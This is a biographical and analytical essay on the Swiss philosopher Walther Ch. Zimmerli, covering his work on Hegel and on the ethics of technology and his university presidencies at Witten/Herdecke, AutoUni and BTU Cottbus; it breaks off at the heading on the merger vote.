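# Walther Ch. Zimmerli: his career as a philosopher of technology and university president

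## Studies and professorships in philosophy, up to 1999

Walther Christoph Zimmerli, born in Zurich on 6 May 1945, is a Swiss philosopher who has written on German idealism, on technology and its ethics and, since the late 1980s, on artificial intelligence. He held chairs of philosophy at German universities from 1978 until the late 1990s, when he moved into university leadership. Since 2013 he has worked mainly on the digitalization of work, science and everyday life. His father was the Old Testament scholar Walther Zimmerli (1907–1983), and catalogues can mix up their entries. The Index Theologicus record *Zimmerli, Walther Ch. 1945-* lists a 1984 memorial ceremony for the father among titles about the son.

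Philosophy of technology is the study of what technology is, how it produces knowledge and how it shapes human life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the field emerged over the last century and a half and has dealt mostly with what technology means for society and culture, and less with technology itself. Zimmerli's work before 1999 belongs largely to that tradition. The ethics of technology (in German, *Technikethik*) is the study of who is responsible for what in making and using technology.

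Most of the dates for Zimmerli's career come from short CVs on the websites of institutes that later hosted him. Library catalogues and a preface he signed in 1985 confirm some of them.

### Studies and the book on Hegel

The fullest CV is *Prof. Dr. Walter Ch. Zimmerli*, from the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS), where he was a fellow in 2022. According to it, Zimmerli spent a term at Yale College and then studied philosophy, German, English and several other subjects at Göttingen and Zurich. Zurich awarded him his doctorate in 1971 and his habilitation in 1978. The habilitation is a qualification after the doctorate that traditionally makes a scholar in German-speaking countries eligible for a professorial chair.

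Zimmerli wrote his doctoral thesis on the first section of the *Differenzschrift*, as German scholars call an early work by G. W. F. Hegel on the difference between the philosophical systems of his contemporaries Fichte and Schelling. He submitted the thesis in February 1971 and published it, lightly revised, as *Die Frage nach der Philosophie* (Zimmerli, 1974), "The Question of Philosophy". In the preface he thanked Rudolf W. Meyer for expert criticism while he was writing it. Meyer had been full professor of the history of philosophy at Zurich since 1967, according to the University of Zurich's register of past lectures.

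The book opens with Zimmerli's complaint that philosophy, which ought to matter in people's lives, had split into an everyday and an academic form. Ordinary speakers used the word for any outlook or maxim ("live and let live, that's my philosophy"), while the academic subject led an almost museum-like existence at the edge of the university. Zimmerli thought philosophers were partly at fault because they had lost touch with the needs of human life that had once sustained their subject, and he did not attribute the split to public ignorance. He quoted a press article's claim that philosophy could hardly keep up with natural science, mathematical logic, linguistics and depth psychology, and treated it as a symptom worth analysing.

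Hegel's text attracted Zimmerli because it deals with how philosophical thinking can begin at all. His main thesis was that Hegel's development from the *Differenzschrift* to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* makes sense only as an attempt to introduce people to philosophy, which Hegel made by coupling historical criticism with systematic criticism. Other scholars had looked for an early logic underlying Hegel's writings of the period, but Zimmerli thought they had the order backwards. On his reading, Hegel first reflects on all the presuppositions of thinking and arrives at a logic only at the end.

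Reviewers disagreed about the book. H. J. Verweyen credited it with "high speculative power" but pointed out that other approaches were possible. Helmut Girndt attacked it in the journal *Hegel-Studien* in 1976, and Zimmerli was still replying sarcastically nine years later. For the second edition of 1986, Zimmerli conceded that by concentrating strictly on the argument he had left out most of the text's prehistory and influence, and he added four essays to make up for this. One of them, from 1979, has some bearing on his later work. It concerns how Hegel could deny that norms follow from his philosophical system and still comment on the politics of his day.

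The CVs do not give the subject of the habilitation thesis.

### The chairs, 1978 to 1998 or 1999

Zimmerli became a full professor of philosophy at the Technical University of Braunschweig in the year of his habilitation. According to FRIAS, he stayed there until 1988, then held a joint chair at Bamberg and Erlangen-Nuremberg until 1996, and then a chair at Marburg.

The CVs differ on when the Marburg period ended. FRIAS gives 1999, as does *Walther Ch. Zimmerli*, a notice from CST, a centre where he was visiting professor in early 2024. The CV at TUM-IAS, the Institute for Advanced Study of the Technical University of Munich, gives 1998 as the end of his chairs. The uncertainty is about a year at most, since FRIAS and TUM-IAS agree that he became president of the private University of Witten/Herdecke in 1999.

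Evidence from outside the CVs is thinner but consistent with them. The entry *Zimmerli, Walther Christoph* in Deutsche Biographie, a German biographical reference work, lists professorships in Braunschweig, Bamberg, Erlangen and Marburg, without dates. Zimmerli signed the preface to the second edition of his Hegel book in "Braunschweig/Atlanta" in September 1985. In it he thanked his students at Zurich, Göttingen and Braunschweig, so he had also taught at Göttingen by then.

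Zimmerli received the Humboldt South Africa Research Award in 1996, the year he moved to Marburg. The award date comes only from FRIAS. TUM-IAS lists visiting positions in South Africa, the United States, Japan and Australia, but gives no dates for them.

### From Hegel to technology

Zimmerli, a Hegel scholar, was interested in technology before he took up his chair at the technical university in Braunschweig. Two years earlier, he had edited *Technik oder: Wissen wir, was wir tun?* (Zimmerli, 1976), "Technology, or: Do We Know What We Are Doing?", which Schwabe in Basel published in a series on current philosophical questions. Editing a volume shows an interest, though not yet a position, but the title already joins two themes of his later work, the knowledge that goes into technology and responsibility for what people do with it.

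Zimmerli also continued to work on Hegel, and he pursued both subjects in parallel for at least a decade. Between 1978 and 1982 he published essays on Schelling's aesthetics, the function of criticism in Hegel's early system and the foundations of Hegel's logic.

During the 1980s he also wrote an essay in English on technology assessment, dealing with forecasts, values and the public's refusal to accept new technologies. Technology assessment is systematic research into the conditions and possible consequences of introducing a technology, done to find conflicts early. According to *German Perspectives*, an encyclopedia survey of German thought on science, technology and ethics, its main theoretical problem is prediction, and it also lacks a well-developed theory of how to value the predicted consequences. A philosopher could contribute more to valuing consequences than to predicting them.

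Zimmerli published several works on technology around the time he moved to Bamberg. *Technik als Natur des westlichen Geistes* (Zimmerli, 1988), "Technology as the Nature of the Western Mind", appeared in the journal *Information Philosophie*. He followed it with *Ethische Probleme der Technikentwicklung* (Zimmerli, 1990), an essay on the ethical problems of developing technology, and then several pieces on responsibility. Across his whole career, the most common headings for his titles in Index Theologicus are "philosophy" (twelve), "technics" (seven) and "human being" (five). These counts are only a rough guide, since the index covers theology and religious studies and is selective.

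### Technology as a form of culture

In the titles of his publications from these years, Zimmerli opposes the view, found in German debates about technology, that technology is a neutral tool. On this view, a person starts with an end, looks for a suitable means, considers the side effects and acts, and the means has no influence on the end. A knife can be used for cooking or for murder, and moral judgement applies to the person who holds it. Culture is treated as separate from technology. According to *Technik und Kultur*, an overview of the German literature, the older opposition between the two held that technology might promote culture and make life more worth living, but did not necessarily belong to culture. The overview describes talk of "two cultures", scientific and literary, as a symptom of this separation, and refers to a 1990 publication by Zimmerli on the theme.

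The first of several steps in the alternative is to deny that technology and culture are opposed. The University of Stuttgart's *zur einleitung*, an introduction to research on the subject, states the general idea that technology is itself an expression of the culture that produces it. A society's machines and networks embody its priorities much as its laws or buildings do.

The second step concerns users, who come to perceive and think differently because they live with a technology. Martin Heidegger laid the groundwork for this idea in the 1920s, when he argued that people use equipment before they consider objects theoretically. He later described technology as a way in which the world appears, in modern times as a stock of resources for people to manipulate.

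If both steps are right, the neutral-tool view fails because it needs ends that exist independently of the means. Someone who chooses a technology has usually formed their wishes, habits and standards of success in a world that earlier technologies shaped, so technology has already played some part in forming their ends. This does not show that technology dictates what people do. The knife, the engineer-philosophers' favourite example, still works for simple cases, but we can no longer assume that those cases are a model for power stations or computer networks.

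Zimmerli's 1988 title presents technology as the nature of the Western mind, whereas German philosophy since Hegel's day has commonly set *Natur* (nature) against *Geist* (mind or spirit). On the most straightforward reading, Western thinking proceeds from technology, which is no longer just one of its products. The word "Western" limits the claim and leaves room for other cultures to relate differently to their tools.

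His own clearest example was the computer. The subtitle of *Künstliche Intelligenz: die Herausforderung der Philosophie durch den Computer* (Zimmerli, 1989) describes artificial intelligence as the computer's challenge to philosophy. When a machine performs tasks that people had thought required intelligence, philosophers have to ask what they meant by intelligence, and the machine then changes the concepts by which its makers understand themselves. A neutral tool, such as a better typewriter, would help a philosopher write without changing the theory of mind.

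Five years later he returned to the subject with an anthology, Zimmerli and Stefan Wolf's *Künstliche Intelligenz: philosophische Probleme* (1994), which appeared in Reclam's inexpensive paperback series, Universal-Bibliothek. Zimmerli and Wolf wrote an introduction of more than thirty pages. The publisher reprinted the book in 2002, which suggests steady demand, probably from teaching. Zimmerli was therefore interested in artificial intelligence well before his post-2013 work on digitalization, though at this stage it was one theme among several, represented by an article and an anthology.

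### What follows for responsibility

On the neutral-tool view, whoever chooses the end and uses the tool is responsible for the result. Christoph Hubig, another German philosopher of technology, accepted this account for tools. In *Verantwortung für die Technik* (Hubig) he argued that modern technology differs in kind from individual action, even where engineers experience it as such, and that responsibility for it is therefore a problem of institutions.

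Zimmerli addressed the same difficulty for readers in industry in *Verantwortung in der Technik-Kultur* (Zimmerli, 1991), "Responsibility in the Culture of Technology", which he published in a journal for glass technologists. Its subtitle raises the question of whether the individual is overburdened. If one of those readers chose a melting process for a factory, the emissions would depend on that choice, but also on the firm's fuel contracts, technical standards written years earlier and customers' expectations of packaging. The engineer could not fairly be held responsible for the whole outcome, but attributing it to "the culture" and holding nobody responsible would demand too little of everyone involved.

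In the same year he spoke on *Verantwortung der Technik* (Zimmerli, 1991) at the German engineers' congress in Berlin. In 1993 his essay *Wandelt sich die Verantwortung mit dem technischen Wandel?* (Zimmerli, 1993), on whether responsibility changes as technology changes, appeared in the second edition of Hans Lenk's collection *Technik und Ethik*. Both brought him close to a discussion that the Society of German Engineers (VDI) had conducted since the 1950s, though he was perhaps not at its centre. The survey *German Perspectives* names Alois Huning, Lenk, Friedrich Rapp and Günter Ropohl as examples of philosophers who took part in the VDI's work. It instead cites a 1997 work by Zimmerli for a more pragmatic theory of knowledge, in which knowing how to do something counts for more than knowing that something is so.

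His 1988 title is in tension with his concern with responsibility. People do not normally answer for their own nature, so if technology is the nature of the Western mind, it is not obvious how members of that culture could be responsible for it. Ropohl, who analysed technology by means of systems theory, avoided the problem. He held that systems of human action, not technology, set aims, and that their products then open up new possibilities of action. In his view, the constraints that look technical are social, and people can change them. A defender of the cultural view can borrow from this and say that a culture, unlike a biological nature, is something its members continue and revise. They would then be responsible for how they revise it, as would the firms, professional bodies and parliaments through which they do so.

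### Gräb-Schmidt's critique

The most extensive discussion of Zimmerli's ethics of technology came from Protestant theology. In *Technikethik und ihre Fundamente* ("The Ethics of Technology and Its Foundations"), Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt (2002) compared his approach with Ropohl's. The book, her habilitation thesis for the Protestant theological faculty at Tübingen, has a part of nearly 150 pages on Zimmerli and one of about 100 on Ropohl.

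Gräb-Schmidt starts from the claim that every ethics rests on a particular understanding of human beings and their reality. She defends this claim against utilitarians, who in her view oversimplify the basic theoretical questions, and against discourse ethics and other procedural approaches. A procedural ethics sets out a way of reaching decisions, such as free argument among everyone affected, rather than directly specifying which actions are right. A norm counts as valid if people could reach it in that way. This approach is attractive for technology policy because people who disagree about what makes a life good may still agree on how to hold a hearing about a power station.

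The case against relying on procedure alone can be reconstructed as follows. A procedure needs rules about who counts as affected, what counts as harm and when consent is free. Each of these rules depends on some view of what people are and what they need. The procedure cannot supply that view, because people need one before they can use the procedure. People who call their ethics merely procedural therefore still rely on a view of human beings, but exclude it from discussion.

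She discusses Zimmerli at length, but it is less clear how far her objection applies to him. She objects to a type of theory, and her publisher's summary does not class his work as that type. She also drew on both men's work to show that the ethics of technology matters for human action in general, not only for technologists. His questions about how to divide responsibility between individuals and larger bodies do invite a procedural answer, and her objection applies to that extent. But his thesis that technology is the nature of the Western mind is clearly not neutral about human beings. If he is open to criticism here, it is more plausibly for not explaining how that thesis relates to his ethics than for having no view of the human being.

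Zimmerli could reply by drawing on his book on Hegel, though he is not known to have done so. In it he praised an introduction to philosophy that proceeds by reflecting on all its presuppositions. He could grant that every ethics contains a view of the human being and add that such views, like any other presupposition, are open to historical and systematic criticism. A public procedure might be one place for this criticism. He could also point out that engineers, regulators and neighbours of a factory still need a way to decide together, even though they do not share a Protestant understanding of freedom, which is where Gräb-Schmidt's own book ends.

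She could answer the first point by saying that anyone who criticizes presuppositions also starts from presuppositions of their own, including a view of the human being. The second point is harder for her to answer, because a foundation that only some of the parties accept cannot by itself settle what all of them should do.

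## Presidencies at Witten/Herdecke and Volkswagen's AutoUni, 1999-2007

In March 1999, Steiger's *Auf den Spuren Humboldts* ("In Humboldt's Footsteps"), an article in the engineers' weekly *VDI Nachrichten*, reported that Zimmerli would be the next president of the private University of Witten/Herdecke. He succeeded the founding president, Konrad Schily, that year. In 2002 Zimmerli moved to Wolfsburg as founding president of AutoUni, Volkswagen's corporate university, and he stayed there until 2007.

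### Germany's first private university

Witten/Herdecke, in the Ruhr, describes itself as the first German university outside state ownership. According to the chronicle in its annual report, the *Tätigkeitsbericht 1999/2000*, the university gained official recognition in 1982, opened with medicine in 1983 and added economics and dentistry in 1984. By the time Zimmerli arrived, it also had faculties of natural sciences and of Studium fundamentale, the part of the degree that all students take outside their own discipline.

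Since 1987 a non-profit limited company had run the university. Zimmerli found a "creative tension" in this arrangement. He knew hardly any university that depended so heavily on students, teachers and staff to help shape it, yet the founders had deliberately chosen a legal form that let managers act quickly and separated the right to advise from the right to decide. The university also had a board of directors alongside its executive board, with six members from academic life (one of them representing the students' society) and six from business. Schily, Zimmerli's predecessor, stayed on as its deputy chairman and so kept a say in the university's affairs.

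The university had no endowment. To win recognition, its founders had needed a bank guarantee of 17 million marks. It relied on donations, fees and, after a favourable review by the national Science Council in 1996, support from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It had already been through a financial crisis in 1994, which the left-wing weekly Jungle World attributed mainly to the withdrawal of the media group Bertelsmann, one of the university's chief sponsors. Schily wrote in Universität Witten/Herdecke's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2002/2003* that a non-state university can never be as secure as a state one, and that this insecurity comes with freedom.

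### The programme of 1999/2000

Zimmerli wanted the university to do more research while keeping teaching its priority. In his first presidential report he called its research excellent in places and underdeveloped in others. The medical faculty in particular had put teaching first since its foundation. He thought that had been right at the time, but that the university had since become successful enough that it would have to measure up to research universities in Germany and abroad.

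Much of what Zimmerli set up in his first year was meant to help the university make decisions. The executive board and the deans began to meet every four weeks as the *Collegium Decanale*, which brought together the people legally responsible for the university and let them coordinate the faculties' work. The executive board also appointed task forces for particular problems. Each had an exact brief and a fixed term, usually three months, after which it reported and normally proposed a solution. Some had finished by the end of the year, and the university had put part of their advice into practice.

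Zimmerli created the "research afternoon", at which the university's most productive researchers exchanged information and discussed how to promote research. After the first two meetings, it was held once per semester. It led to three task forces, on clinical research, on work between medicine and the natural sciences, and on work between economics and the Studium fundamentale. They suggested graduate colleges, research groups and a centre for clinical research. Zimmerli also promised a public report on the research of all academic staff, which Universität Witten/Herdecke published in 2002 as the 671-page *Forschungsbericht 1998–2000*.

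Zimmerli had less to do with the best-known teaching reform of these years, the model curriculum in medicine. It started in spring 2000 and had its ceremonial opening that autumn. Zimmerli himself noted that it had been long in preparation, and he presented it as joint work by the executive board and the faculty. The reorganisation of the Studium fundamentale into areas of competence was more clearly part of his programme. He argued that other universities had copied the old version, and that a university that exists to be a model has to move on once others follow it.

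He also looked for new subjects that combined the university's existing strengths. One task force examined medical technology and another legal training for economists, which would have suited the economics faculty's work on family firms and mergers. He visited seventeen American universities and concluded that general student exchange was no longer the best way to work with the leading ones. He preferred to begin with joint research among colleagues and let selected teachers and students follow. An agreement with Stellenbosch University in South Africa covered medicine, economics and the Studium fundamentale. It was one of several agreements he hoped to build into worldwide networks of five to seven institutes in each field.

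Almost all of this comes from Zimmerli's own account of his first year, so it is good evidence of his intentions but weaker evidence of his achievements. He did arrange outside scrutiny. The university contracted the Centre for Higher Education Development, a body attached to the Bertelsmann Foundation, to evaluate several departments, and the consultants Kienbaum to review spending and the prospects of the dental clinic.

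### Study as a stage of life

Zimmerli's talk *Lebensabschnitt Studium* ("Study as a Stage of Life"), published in a journal of higher education research, shows the thinking behind the programme more clearly (Zimmerli, 2001). He said he would speak more as a philosopher than as a university president, but would draw on his experience of running a private university. He argued that studying had always been part-time and lifelong, since students had long done a great deal besides studying and people had long gone on learning after their degrees.

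Zimmerli thought that more now depended on later learning. He said that about 80 percent of graduates had so far practised the profession they had trained for until they retired. He expected this to fall to about 20 percent, and thought that half or more of current students would have to retrain completely between one and three times. He gave no source for these numbers, but his argument does not need them to be exact. If knowledge in every field goes out of date within a working life, a first degree is only the first of several periods of study, and a university that teaches only people in their twenties neglects most of its potential students. Zimmerli accused German universities of missing this change. When one year's dentistry students graduated from Witten/Herdecke, he welcomed them as new students of continuing education.

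Zimmerli himself raised the concern that lifelong learning of this kind subordinates a person's whole life to the labour market, borrowing from Jürgen Habermas the idea that systems such as the economy "colonise" everyday life. A dentist who once spent free evenings on art history would now spend them on new implant techniques. Zimmerli answered that blind rejection and uncritical acceptance were equally useless, and that people needed to relearn the art of making distinctions. He therefore wanted universities to educate the personality as well as pass on knowledge, as Wilhelm von Humboldt had.

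This only partly answers the worry, and Zimmerli never explained how good judgement would give a dentist the evenings back. His main example was a food chemist, head of research at Nestlé, who told him that after twenty years the only part of his university education he still used was the philosophy, because it had taught him to communicate, to argue and not to be impressed by big words. In that story, education of the personality is valuable because it is useful at work. Zimmerli also argued that people who know nothing by heart have no reserve to draw on when they ask who they are, but he gave this reason much less room.

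Zimmerli called the state of German higher education a second educational catastrophe, after the one that the philosopher Georg Picht had warned of in 1964. He meant both the neglect of personality and a lack of what he called vertical differentiation: universities could not choose their students or charge fees for a first degree, professors were on uniform pay scales, and hardly anyone dared to say that universities should form an elite. He wanted equal chances of admission and competition afterwards.

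He was more moderate about private universities in general than this suggests. He told his audience that the others were at least as good as Witten/Herdecke, and that students at state universities would increasingly mix theory and practice too. He valued private status for the freedom it gave, but within limits. When a caller from England offered to buy the university, he said it was not for sale, but when asked whether that held at any price, he caught himself working out what it might be worth. In a lecture on medical education the same year, he argued that training doctors is a political matter whether the institution is private or public, because a community that shares the costs of medicine through insurance has an interest in how it is organised.

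Zimmerli's evidence for the Witten/Herdecke model was a study done for the state's science ministry in spring 2000. It found that the university's graduates in medicine, economics, dentistry and biochemistry finished fastest and had the best examination results. He attributed this partly to practical work built into the degree. Economics students had a free day every week for it and were each matched with one of about 670 mentor firms. But Witten/Herdecke also selected its own students, a freedom he said other universities lacked, and selection alone could explain a good part of the difference.

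### What lasted, and the departure in 2002

Schily took charge again in May 2002 and stepped down for good at the end of 2003. Wolfgang Wintermeyer, who then led the management, thanked him in Universität Witten/Herdecke's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2003/2004* for returning in a "critical phase" and wrote of a financial crisis that had worried the university's friends for two years. At the start of the 2003/04 business year, there was a real possibility that institutes and chairs would close. August Oetker, who chaired the board of directors, blamed the weak economy of the preceding years. The university ended the year with a surplus of about one million euros.

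It is unclear why Zimmerli left. The crisis and Volkswagen's offer came in the same year, and either could have come first. He left a university in financial trouble, and its founder had to return to stabilise it, but the dates do not establish that Zimmerli's programme caused the deficit or that the board forced him out.

Several of his projects continued after his presidency. By 2003 the Studium fundamentale taught three competences (reflection, communication and artistic practice), and the university kept Thursdays free of other classes so that all students could attend. The faculty had added a six-semester bachelor's degree in philosophy and cultural studies. In its first year of selling services such as seminars for managers, the faculty earned 450,000 euros. The centre for clinical research was operating by 2004, mainly producing studies for the pharmaceutical industry. Wintermeyer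 credited continuing education, which Zimmerli had pressed for, with helping the university to cover more of its own costs.

The economics faculty was in worse shape. Applications had fallen, and outside auditors recommended a fresh start in content and structure. Zimmerli had counted its research on family firms and mergers among the university's new core competences.

### The plan for AutoUni

A corporate university is an institution that a company runs to educate its own staff. In Germany, where only state-recognised institutions can award degrees, it is often little more than a training department. Volkswagen planned something more ambitious. Peter Hartz, the management board member responsible for personnel, started the project. He is better known for the German labour-market reforms named after him. According to *Schule der Humanität* (2002), from the architecture news service BauNetz,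 Hartz wanted AutoUni to offer academic teaching and establish a new way of developing the group's employees. It would cover economics and technology and have its own "School of Humanities".

Volkswagen appointed Zimmerli in 2002, although one of his CVs, unlike the others, gives 1999. Steiger's article and the Witten/Herdecke reports place him in Witten from 1999, and the Technical University of Munich (TUM 2005) gives 2002 as the year Volkswagen founded AutoUni. His CVs also record an honorary doctorate from Stellenbosch in 2002, after he had signed the cooperation agreement there, and an honorary professorship in 2003 at Braunschweig, where he had held his first chair.

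AutoUni's stated aims closely match the talk of 2001. It was to offer interdisciplinary postgraduate programmes with academic standards and an international outlook, and to develop its students' personalities as well as their skills. Its students were the mid-career people whom Zimmerli had accused German universities of ignoring. In the talk he had also complained about a "grey market" in continuing education, where adventurers with no authority to certify anything offered courses of unknown quality. A company teaching its own staff was open to the same suspicion, and cooperation with established universities was one way to address it.

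On 12 October 2005 Zimmerli signed a cooperation agreement in Munich with Wolfgang Herrmann, president of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and Bernd Pischetsrieder, Volkswagen's chief executive. The partners agreed to hold courses together, share equipment and plan joint research, and TUM was to help develop AutoUni's concept. Zimmerli praised the leadership of TUM, a state university, for its entrepreneurial thinking. AutoUni still wanted help with its concept three years after its foundation, which suggests that it was far from finished.

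Schily, back at Witten/Herdecke, had already stated the main objection to such institutions, though he did not mention AutoUni. In his 2002/03 report he wrote that neither the state nor business should claim to govern universities, and that even universities close to business benefit from others that experiment in independence. A corporate university does not have this independence, because the company that pays for it also decides what it teaches and whether it continues. Zimmerli could have replied that AutoUni was an addition to the independent universities and would draw on them as partners. That is a fair answer about the teaching, but it would not protect the institution if the company changed its plans.

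### What Volkswagen built and kept

The architect Gunter Henn presented the campus on 11 November 2002. Five buildings, which he called modules, would stand along a street with a meeting place, the "Agora", in the middle. Each would consist of two slanting blocks joined by glazed passages, with an X-shaped floor plan. The buildings would have cost 40 million euros each, or 200 million in total. According to *AutoUni Mobile Life Campus* by Kardorff Ingenieure, the firm that designed the lighting, the master plan also included a boarding house and a communications forum on a site of 15 hectares.

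Work on the first module was due to start in spring 2003 and finish at the end of 2004. The ground-breaking took place on 20 November 2003, and BauNetz's *Auto-Uni(on)* (2003) still gave the end of 2004 as the completion date. *Mobile Life Campus*, by the project's structural engineers, Werner Sobek, dates construction to 2004-2005. It gives a floor area of 25,000 square metres, arranged around a glass-covered atrium, and names three schools: economics and business administration, science and technology, and humanities and social sciences.

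The 25,000 square metres were almost certainly the first module alone. At 40 million euros, that comes to 1,600 euros per square metre, a believable price for an office and teaching building at the time. If that area had been the whole campus, the price would have been 8,000 euros per square metre. Volkswagen therefore seems to have got about a fifth of the planned teaching space, roughly a year late, though the humanities were still one of the three schools.

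By 2013 AutoUni was a different kind of institution. *Professional development at university level*, a page in Volkswagen's annual report for that year, places it under the Volkswagen Group Academy, the company's training organisation. AutoUni's eight institutes offered lectures, conferences and study modules that ended with an examination. It developed its courses with partner universities and tailored them to the group's occupational fields. The main subjects that year included electric drives, lightweight construction and sustainable transport, and the page does not mention the humanities.

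AutoUni had also grown in some respects. It ran programmes at Volkswagen sites in Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Spain and China, and it supported the group's doctoral students, more than 420 of them in Germany, with writing seminars and a colloquium. These students did their research in company departments on topics relevant to Volkswagen. AutoUni still had the partnership with universities that Zimmerli had sought and the commitment to mid-career education, but the company had dropped the idea of a university with a broad purpose of its own.

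AutoUni lost an important supporter when Volkswagen changed chief executives. DW's *VW Takes New Road* reported on 17 November 2006 that Martin Winterkorn, the head of Audi, would replace Pischetsrieder on 1 January 2007. Pischetsrieder had signed the TUM agreement in person, and TUM called him a trailblazer for AutoUni.

But AutoUni's position had weakened before then. Volkswagen's chronicle *1992 to 2015* describes cost-cutting as the priority under Pischetsrieder, with a programme to improve performance from 2004. Hartz, who had started AutoUni, left the management board in July 2005, according to Universität Trier's *Peter Hartz*. Peter Tropschuh, an engineer from Audi, took over responsibility for AutoUni in 2006, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Peter F. Tropschuh*. Winterkorn's 2007 strategy, by contrast, was to grow, so a shortage of money better explains a cutback before he arrived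 than one afterwards.

Winterkorn may have influenced what AutoUni became. Tropschuh came from the company Winterkorn was running, and his appointment, dated "2006", could have come in the last weeks of the year, when the succession was already settled. But Winterkorn is unlikely to have started AutoUni's decline, since the cost-cutting and Hartz's departure both came earlier, and there is no direct evidence that he ordered the reduction. Zimmerli left in 2007 for a state university, the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus.

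## President of BTU Cottbus and the dispute over its merger, 2007-2013

Zimmerli began a six-year term as president of the Brandenburg University of Technology (BTU) in Cottbus in May 2007. BTU was the only technical university in Brandenburg, the state that surrounds Berlin. It was in Lusatia, a brown-coal region with a weak economy and a shrinking population. Hochschule Lausitz, a university of applied sciences about 40 kilometres away in Senftenberg, trained students for professional practice and worked closely with local firms.

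It had never been quite clear why the region needed both a technical university and a university of applied sciences. Brandenburg founded the technical university, BTU, in Cottbus in 1991. In 1992 the Wissenschaftsrat, Germany's national Science Council, advised that the city should also have a university of applied sciences, according to the council's 2016 evaluation, *Stellungnahme zum Neuordnungskonzept der Hochschulregion Lausitz*. In 2002 the council asked BTU for a clearer research profile and closer cooperation with its neighbour.

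### Aims and figures

Zimmerli's slogan on arrival was that BTU's reputation should first become as good as the university already was, and that the university should then become as good as its reputation. According to BTU News (2013), the university's own newspaper, he built BTU's 2007 mission statement around the *Reallabor*, or real-world laboratory. Cottbus had demographic change, the rebuilding of cities, damaged landscapes and new energy systems in its own region, while other universities studied them in the laboratory. He narrowed the research profile to materials, building, energy and the environment, with information technology as a common theme.

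Zimmerli took personal charge of recruiting students from abroad. He also wanted BTU to join the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research, whose membership is a mark of standing. To help BTU gain membership, he set up an innovation fund and research incentives, and put most of the money from the university's performance agreement with the state into doctoral training.

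Zimmerli also worked on education policy outside Cottbus, as responsible editor of a white paper on the future of education that the Swiss academies of sciences published in 2009.

The figures he used to describe his presidency are the university's own:

| | 2007 | 2012/13 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 4,644 | 6,972 |
| First-year students | 1,135 | 2,133 |
| Students from abroad | 957 | 1,217 |
| First-year students from abroad | 223 | 489 |
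| Third-party funding | €16 million | €26 million |

The counts vary slightly with the date. BTU News (2012) gave 489 foreign students among 2,154 first-years in its December issue. By Zimmerli's account, only about 30 percent of new students still came from Brandenburg, while another 30 percent came from Berlin, 16 percent from western Germany and 24 percent from abroad. He concluded that BTU had uncoupled itself from the region's demographic decline.

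Most of the growth in enrolment came from inside Germany. The student body grew by half while the number of students from abroad rose by about a quarter, so their share fell from roughly 21 to 18 percent. Among first-year students, however, their share rose from about 20 to 23 percent.

Zimmerli explained at the time that the 2012 intake was also partly a result of state policy. The science ministry had refused BTU's request to cap admissions in popular subjects, and new enrolments rose by 97 percent in business administration and 83 percent in architecture. New enrolments fell by about half in mathematics, computing, science and engineering, the core of a technical university.

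In June 2013 Zimmerli named two failures. BTU had not carried out an internal restructuring he had started in 2010, which he thought would probably have spared it much of the merger debate. It had also applied to the DFG for a preliminary review only in April 2013.

### The plan for a single university

The state government had appointed an expert commission on higher education in Lusatia in May 2010. The commission reported in February 2012 that BTU and Hochschule Lausitz both had trouble filling some of their courses, and expected this to get worse because they offered similar engineering degrees. It thought better of Hochschule Lausitz than of BTU, which in its view had not reached the research strength expected of a technical university. It blamed this partly on the region's economy and competition from Berlin and Dresden, and partly on the two institutions' failure to coordinate their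 development.

The commission called for a "radical" restructuring but advised keeping both institutions. Each would have three faculties of its own, and they would share two more, as well as centres for doctoral training, student recruitment and continuing education. A second commission, which looked at the whole state, endorsed this plan in June 2012 and proposed a holding structure to implement it.

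That same month the science minister, Sabine Kunst, went further and announced that one new university would replace the two. On 16 October the cabinet of Social Democrats and the Left Party approved the bill. The government cited the holding proposal in support of the bill, taking "holding" to mean two kinds of higher education under one management. The second commission's wording left some room for this interpretation, but the first commission had plainly wanted two institutions.

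In a government statement carried by the local news site Niederlausitz Aktuell, Kunst said the law would make courses more attractive and research more focused, so that students would still come to Lusatia in ten or twenty years. Her most concrete argument was that people whose school certificate admitted them only to universities of applied sciences could take suitable bachelor's degrees at the new university, then decide whether to start work or take a practical or theoretical master's degree. She also planned new degrees in health and nursing, and promised more money. The government wanted the merger because it believed that, with student numbers falling, two independent institutions would not survive in the long run.

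### Partial integration

BTU had presented its own plan on 7 May 2012 and revised it over the summer. This plan for "partial integration" would have kept BTU as a technical university and moved most of Hochschule Lausitz's professors in electrical and mechanical engineering, computing, civil engineering, architecture and process engineering into the matching BTU institutes in Cottbus.

Hochschule Lausitz would have kept its own president and senate and concentrated on health, business and social subjects, including its degrees in music education. The two institutions would have jointly run a graduate school, a continuing education centre and a college to prepare new students, with a temporary board overseeing the reform. BTU argued that this plan needed no new law, would give each institution a clear profile and would win the support of the people who had to carry it out.

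The plan addressed the commission's main complaint, the duplicated engineering courses, without dissolving either institution. But it favoured BTU, because Hochschule Lausitz would have lost its technical subjects. In the longer term BTU meant to offer these only as university degrees, which would have closed the practical route into engineering that Kunst wanted to keep open. The plan is also hard to reconcile with BTU's argument that the two types of institution should remain distinct, since only one of them would still have taught engineering in the region.

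In his main public objections, Zimmerli said that the state could not force a merger on people who firmly opposed it, and doubted that anyone could market a university with two kinds of degree outside the region. When 2,000 people formed a human chain around the campus in October 2012, he told them that the university's leadership supported them, and recommended restructuring both institutions under a supervisory board.

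His colleagues focused more on the government's conduct. The senate complained that the cabinet had decided eight days before parliament was due to hear a citizens' initiative, which had collected 42,000 signatures for keeping both institutions. The senate's chair, Magdalena Mißler-Behr, said that the minister had avoided discussion with the people affected. Christiane Hipp, dean of the engineering faculty, objected to the merger itself because she thought university and applied degrees had to remain separate.

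BTU's most detailed attack on the bill was a speech to parliament's science committee in early December, which Niederlausitz Aktuell published. It reads like Zimmerli's, but the attribution is uncertain. The speaker denied that the two institutions had failed to cooperate and pointed to their joint institute and degree in civil engineering, which two foundations had supported with half a million euros. To show BTU's strength, the speaker said that its third-party funding had equalled more than 60 percent of its core budget in 2011. Such funding was unusually high that year, reaching €34 million partly through one-off effects, and then fell back to €26 million.

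The speech also included predictions that the merger would cost considerably more than keeping both institutions, that the university would absorb the university of applied sciences and do less research itself, that younger high performers would leave, and that the two groups of professors would quarrel for decades.

### The open letter, the vote and the end of the presidency

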